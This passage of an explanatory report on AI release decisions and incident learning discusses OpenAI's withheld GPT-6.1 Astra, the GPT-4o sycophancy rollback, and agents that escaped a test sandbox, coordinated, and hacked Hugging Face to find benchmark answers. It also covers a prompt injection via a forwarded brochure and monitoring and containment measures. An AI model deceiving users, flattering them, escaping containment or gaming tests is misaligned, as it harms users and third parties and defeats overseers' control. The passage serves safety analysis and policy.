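The decision is a counterexample to one criticism of pre-release testing. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six early red-teaming exercises, none of which had led a developer to withhold a model. In this case, internal testing led OpenAI to withhold one. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had strong products to sell. A company with nothing else to launch would find the same decision much harder.

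### Anthropic delays a model by six weeks

Anthropic announced its delay on November 30. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that without matching safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorized actions such as hacking. The company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and answers, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

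| | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic, latest frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | No release | Six-week delay and limited staff use |
| Disclosed grounds | High levels of deception; exceeding the user's request without asking | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard; risk of unauthorized actions |
| Company's judgment | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | More capable models need better classifiers, and six weeks may be enough |
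| Figure that would help outsiders | How often the behavior occurred, compared with GPT-6 Astra | How many dangerous requests the classifiers miss, and the target |

In safety-case terms, OpenAI rejected a claim about the model, while Anthropic rejected a claim about its safeguards. Anthropic can improve its classifiers without changing the model and then test them on new attacks. Deceptive behavior is part of the model, so OpenAI would have to retrain the model or build safeguards that work even when the model's reports are false.

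A six-week delay creates a temptation to release the model when the time is up. Amodei partly addressed this by saying that Anthropic could wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether Anthropic was satisfied, but they could judge whether the delay had worked if it published a target, such as the share of previously unseen attacks that the classifiers must stop.

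Anthropic's August argument and its November delay are compatible, because the company had argued that its safeguards were sufficient for the models it then had, and later found its classifiers inadequate for more capable ones. A general assurance that a company's safeguards are strong goes out of date with each new model. Amodei also has a competitive aim, to encourage other companies to support a wider halt. That is another reason to want the figures, though it doesn't make the reported weakness less real.

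### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

In both cases, the company that built the model also ran tests, set the standard and announced the result. Its employees know the model best, but their employer earns money from releases.

The European Commission's chapter addresses this by separating responsibilities within the company. Under Measure 8.1, a developer can assign oversight to a board committee and responsibility for managing the risk to the executives who run research or products. A different senior executive, who must not run research or products, monitors their work. An auditor or similar person then reports to the board on whether the process is adequate. This separation is weaker than it looks if one chief executive sets launch dates and the pay of everyone below the board.

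The Code requires outside evaluators to have expertise in the risk, good information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. "Independent external" means that the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The developer must include any available reports from these evaluators in its report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The Code makes outside evaluation the default, whereas OpenAI's May framework provides only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

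Independence can conflict with access. An evaluator who uses only the public service can publish freely but may never see internal logs or the model without its safeguards. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, giving them "employee-like access" to its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a similar pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Embedded evaluators can find things that outsiders would miss, but they depend on the developer for future access. A developer could reduce this dependence by promising access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluators report.

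Secrecy is sometimes justified because a detailed account of a working attack can help criminals, but secrecy can also hide an embarrassing result. When evaluators test a model already on the market, the Code lets the developer delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. It also bars developers from retaliating against these evaluators, provided they follow rules such as not misusing confidential data.

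The Code protects a developer's employees less clearly when they talk to outside evaluators. One of its non-retaliation provisions covers the evaluators. Another, listed as a sign of a healthy risk culture, covers people who give information about systemic risks to the competent authorities. METR is a nonprofit, so an employee who speaks to it doesn't clearly fall under either provision. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, and OpenAI's November protocols include a section on employee discussions. Employees who think the rules keep evaluators from learning about a danger would still need a protected way to reach a regulator.

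Fast release schedules make this harder. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, so a new evaluation could be due before the last one was finished. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, its preparedness chief, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automation speeds up benchmarks, but it can't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial with beginners. Evaluators can start earlier, on unfinished versions of a model, and then repeat the tests whose results are most likely to change in the final version. If they still run out of time, the developer can limit the release to the uses they have assessed.

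Governments could supply evaluators who don't depend on developers for income. OpenAI supports government tests before release, as well as independent assessments. But according to Axios, the US federal review was voluntary in August 2026 and its details weren't public. According to Johnson, Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence determine when a pause is warranted. That would shift part of the judgment from companies to the government.

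## How an incident changes later tests and releases

To make further incidents less likely, a developer has to use what it learns about the cause of each one to change its tests, threat model and safeguards, and then check whether its original reasons for releasing the system still hold.

### From a root cause to a reopened decision

The engineering firm found three causes for the October leak. A new version of the model had followed instructions hidden in a supplier's brochure, nobody had retested the agent after the update, and the hold on restricted material couldn't detect a paraphrased price.

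Before repairing anything, the firm turned the leak into a test, which the faulty version had failed in 11 of 50 trials during the investigation. If the faulty version had always passed, the test would probably have been missing something that caused the leak, and a pass after the repair would not have shown that the repair worked. The firm then stopped the agent from opening bids while answering outside mail and ran the test again.

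The firm also had to change its threat model, which had described a competitor who writes to the firm directly. The brochure came from a real supplier who had forwarded it without knowing what it contained, and a filter that trusts known senders would not stop that. The firm added the trusted sender who passes on someone else's material, which gave its red team a new goal and its monitoring staff a new pattern to watch for. The missing retest called for a rule that no update goes live until somebody has repeated the tests.

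Finally, the firm reviewed its decision to give all 400 employees outside mail, which had relied on 300 clean trials of the hold. The trials were sound, but they counted only attached files and copied passages, so they provided no evidence about paraphrases. If the firm had repaired the agent without reviewing the decision, it would have restored outside mail for reasons that were no longer valid.

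### Four kinds of incident

How much an incident should change later tests and releases depends on what people expected beforehand. In its first threat model, the firm predicted about two leaks a year. The table shows four ways later events might compare with the firm's expectations.

| Case | Example at the firm | Earlier evidence that it undermines | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
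| Harm within the estimated rate | Two leaks in a year | None, though the firm may decide that two leaks are too many after all | Tests, threat model and safeguards |
| A rate set too low | Seven leaks in a year | The measured failure rate, or the estimate of how many attacks to expect | Red-team findings about which attacks work |
| A failed safeguard | The hold lets a copied passage through | Tests of the hold, and any clean result that depended on it | Measurements made with the hold switched off |
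| A threat nobody had considered | A translation tool keeps confidential text on an outside server | The claim that the threat model covers every serious route | Results for the other routes |

Counting leaks helps separate bad luck from a bad estimate. If leaks happen independently at an average of λ a year, the chance of exactly k leaks in a year is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. With λ = 2, the firm would see three or more leaks in about 32 percent of years, so three leaks are no reason to discard the estimate. It would see seven or more in only about 0.5 percent of years. The three emails in October count as one event because a single brochure caused all of them.

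One incident can be enough to cast doubt on a very low estimated rate of harm. If a developer expects a certain harm once in a hundred years and it happens in the first year, either something with a 1 percent chance has occurred or the estimate was wrong. The developer then has to look for the error in the estimate. Its tests may have understated how often an attack succeeds, or it may have expected too few attackers. Further testing would correct only the first of these mistakes.

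A failed safeguard can undermine test results that seem unrelated to it. If a red team found no problems while the mail filter was on, that is weak evidence of how the agent will behave once someone gets past the filter.

When an incident reveals a threat nobody had considered, the earlier test results are still true but incomplete. The incident also raises doubts about how the firm drew up its threat model, since a method that missed one threat may have missed others.

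Real incidents often combine these cases. October's leak happened because a safeguard didn't work on paraphrases, but the firm had recorded that gap before launch and hadn't estimated how often it would matter. A developer has a motive to say that any incident falls within the expected rate, because then it doesn't have to change anything. Outsiders can check this claim only if the developer published the rate before the incident.

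### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

Developers that sign the European Commission's safety and security chapter commit to reassessing their work after some incidents. The chapter distinguishes a Framework, which contains the developer's general rules for managing risk, from a Model Report, in which the developer argues that the risks from a particular model are acceptable.

Under Measure 1.3, a developer must assess its Framework every 12 months once its model is on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework has become inadequate or that it isn't following the Framework. A serious incident or near miss gives it such grounds if it probably shows that at least one model's risks are unacceptable. In the assessment, the developer checks whether the Framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months.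 It must also list any times it broke the Framework and explain why.

Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report when something has materially undermined the case for a model. The listed grounds again include serious incidents and near misses, as well as new tools, changed uses, and developments that make earlier tests a poor guide to real behavior. The update requires a full risk assessment, so it can lead the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. If the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define.

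Both measures also cover incidents involving similar models, so an incident involving another company's model can be a reason to reassess. The Code defines similar models as those the developer assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar abilities, tendencies and circumstances of use.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed hacks that AI models carried out on their own. Only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the companies had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake. A developer whose safety case depends on isolating its models should therefore learn most from OpenAI's incident, while one whose agents already work online should look more closely at the others. Both need the affected company to publish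 enough detail for them to compare the incident with their own systems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing people. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

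OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launch:

| Source | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including on behavior | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | People may like an answer that is bad for them |
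| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy |

OpenAI launched the update because of positive results from a user trial, despite a few people's unease. It later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial would not necessarily have helped. Thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences measure whether users like an answer, and flattery can raise both. When a failure raises the score, more data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. The experts' comments were vague, but the experts were judging something other than whether they liked an answer, so OpenAI should have investigated the comments before launch.

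The same weakness had affected training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning, and it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account days later, it added that the changes had combined to cause the problem. This suggests a different remedy, which is to test the combined model for harms that no single change causes.

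Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned that concern into a release test, so it had little effect on the launch decision.

OpenAI recovered fairly quickly. It watched early use for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

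OpenAI also changed its launch rules. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for false statements and deception mainly tracked progress. OpenAI committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or testers' judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and promised to explain known limitations even for small updates. In September 2026, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception.

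The new rule is better than the old one, but it doesn't specify how much unease among testers should stop a launch. With enough testers, somebody will probably dislike every new version. A company could decide in advance that, for example, if two testers independently report the same problem, it will run a targeted test and hold the launch until it has the result.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

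In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that it had turned off the classifiers that stop models from pursuing high-risk hacking. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that had escaped the isolated test environment broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the tasks.

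Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. It attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

Hugging Face detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's responders first tried a model from a leading US laboratory, but its cyber safeguards hindered their work. They then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its program for trusted defenders. Developers usually test safeguards by counting the harmful requests that get through. This case gives them a reason to also count the legitimate requests from incident responders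 that safeguards block.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on July 7, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

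The incident response stopped too early with that repair. It removed particular weaknesses, but much of the cause remained because the leaders of the response hadn't recognized how important the agents' communication was. A test that checked only the repaired weaknesses would have passed.

Most of the assumptions in the next table were implicit in how OpenAI ran its tests.

| Assumption | What happened |
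|---|---|
| Agents with no direct internet connection can't reach the internet | They found indirect routes, both before and after the July repair |
| Agents working on separate tasks work alone | They shared discoveries and divided up the work |
| An agent gives up on a task it can't solve | Agents rarely gave up; 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved |
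| A correct answer demonstrates hacking skill | Agents looked for the answers instead of doing the tasks as intended |
| A closed test doesn't need the safeguards that protect customers | The test ran without them, and without automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning |
| Staff will recognize a serious warning | Warnings in May and June didn't stop the tests |

The escape was a safeguard failure, because OpenAI had designed the environment to prevent unauthorized network activity and had tested it. The cooperation between agents was closer to a threat nobody had considered. Together they undermined the evidence that the environment was secure.

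They also made the ExploitGym scores less reliable, since an agent that has found an answer elsewhere may lack the skill the task is meant to measure. But the break-in was stronger evidence of hacking ability than a score, because the agents had defeated a real company's defenses.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have made a large difference. In a test it created after the incident, its production software and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These are good reasons to extend the safeguards to internal tests, but they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would work in the next incident, because OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting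 this kind of behavior.

### Three conditions for restarting

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on July 20. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. In August it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that.

OpenAI also revised its threat model. The technical report advises organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. OpenAI's new design assumes that a model may already have taken over one part of the research environment, and uses several independent barriers to contain it.

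For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. After a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Fortune (2026) reports that the company still released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the incident. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

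In a further stop from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The table compares the conditions for restarting after each stop.

| Restart | Reason for stopping | Conditions or new arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| July 7 | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Repair of the known weaknesses and tighter access |
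| August, one type of work at a time | The Hugging Face incident, and possible Critical cyber ability in Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, evidence from smaller ones that models behave as intended |
| October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training with no live internet access, repeated attacks on the containment by OpenAI's strongest models, and a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order |

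The arrangements in the bottom row come from OpenAI's descriptions in October and November, so some may have been completed after training restarted.

The September event is a reason to doubt that the August measures were complete. OpenAI had designed them so that one compromised component would not give a model internet access. A month later, a model had some access anyway, either because several barriers had failed or because the controls didn't yet cover that work. Taking training offline goes further than filtering connections, because staff no longer have to predict which permitted connection a model might misuse.

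An offline environment also needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's red-teaming agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The July incident shaped this testing, as the red team deliberately tried to cause the behavior that had surprised OpenAI in July.

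OpenAI set these conditions and itself judged whether it had met them. "More evidence of alignment" could mean a tenfold drop in unauthorized actions or a few encouraging tests. If the safety documentation that OpenAI proposed during the September pause includes a measurable condition for restarting, a regulator can check whether the company met it first.

### Tests that catch only the last incident

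A test copied from an incident helps catch a repeat of it, and repeats do happen. OpenAI's models, for example, reached the internet without permission in May, July and September. But OpenAI warns that "Future incidents may not resemble this one", and a developer that tests only for the old form of an attack may wrongly conclude that its fix also works against other forms.

Suppose the supplier of the engineering firm's model trains it to ignore the October brochure. With the firm's other safeguards off, the retrained model discloses no prices in 300 repetitions of the original task. Testers who have never seen the brochure then write 300 new messages with hidden instructions, and the model discloses a price in response to 24 of them. The firm should base its decision on this 8 percent failure rate, because the original task alone would suggest that the problem is gone.

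Training on examples of bad behavior can also make that behavior harder to find later. The European Commission's chapter cites this as an example of a limitation developers should describe in their Model Reports. A model might learn to avoid the wording a monitor detects and continue the behavior in another form. If the same monitor supplies the training signal and evaluates the result, a passing result is weak evidence that the training worked.

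The usual remedy is to withhold some tests. The firm could write 40 variants of the October attack, give the supplier 25 to work with and keep 15 for the release decision. The supplier should also exclude the withheld variants from training data. The Code mentions canary strings for this purpose. These unique markers help developers find and remove test material. Once the supplier has seen the withheld variants and fixed the failures they revealed, those variants no longer provide an independent check, and new ones are needed.

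Developers can turn near misses into new tests before anyone suffers serious harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model that works for long periods revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its test environment. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

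It published this account on July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The resulting deployment safeguards were deliberately turned off in the cyber test. This shows that a lesson from one kind of use may not be applied to another unless someone is responsible for doing so.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. The six cases all involved unreleased models. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) lists hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online among them. A developer can turn each of these into a set of related tests, even if the original event did little damage.

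Near misses are also more common than serious incidents, so they can reveal a change sooner. If the firm has three leaks in one quarter and one in the next, chance could easily explain the drop. If the hold blocks 90 unneeded disclosures by the agent in the first quarter and 45 in the second, with similar use, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a better hold would turn some leaks into blocked attempts, so near misses could rise while the firm became safer. The firm should therefore count all attempts, blocked or not, and report the share that got through.

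A dramatic incident can also distort priorities. Suppose attacks through hidden instructions cause one leak a year, which costs the firm $200,000, while the agent's ordinary mistakes with attachments cause 30 small leaks that cost $10,000 each. The mistakes cost $300,000 in total, but each one attracts less attention than October's leak. If the firm moves nearly all its testers to hidden instructions, it will neglect the larger loss. Similarly, a developer that moved every tester to containment after the Hugging Face incident would be more likely to miss another sycophantic update, which involves no break-in and may please the people it harms.

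The firm can use October's leak to plan half of its testers' time and divide the other half according to expected losses, including those from ordinary mistakes. It should also keep a few days for open-ended testing, since its loss estimates leave out threats nobody has considered.
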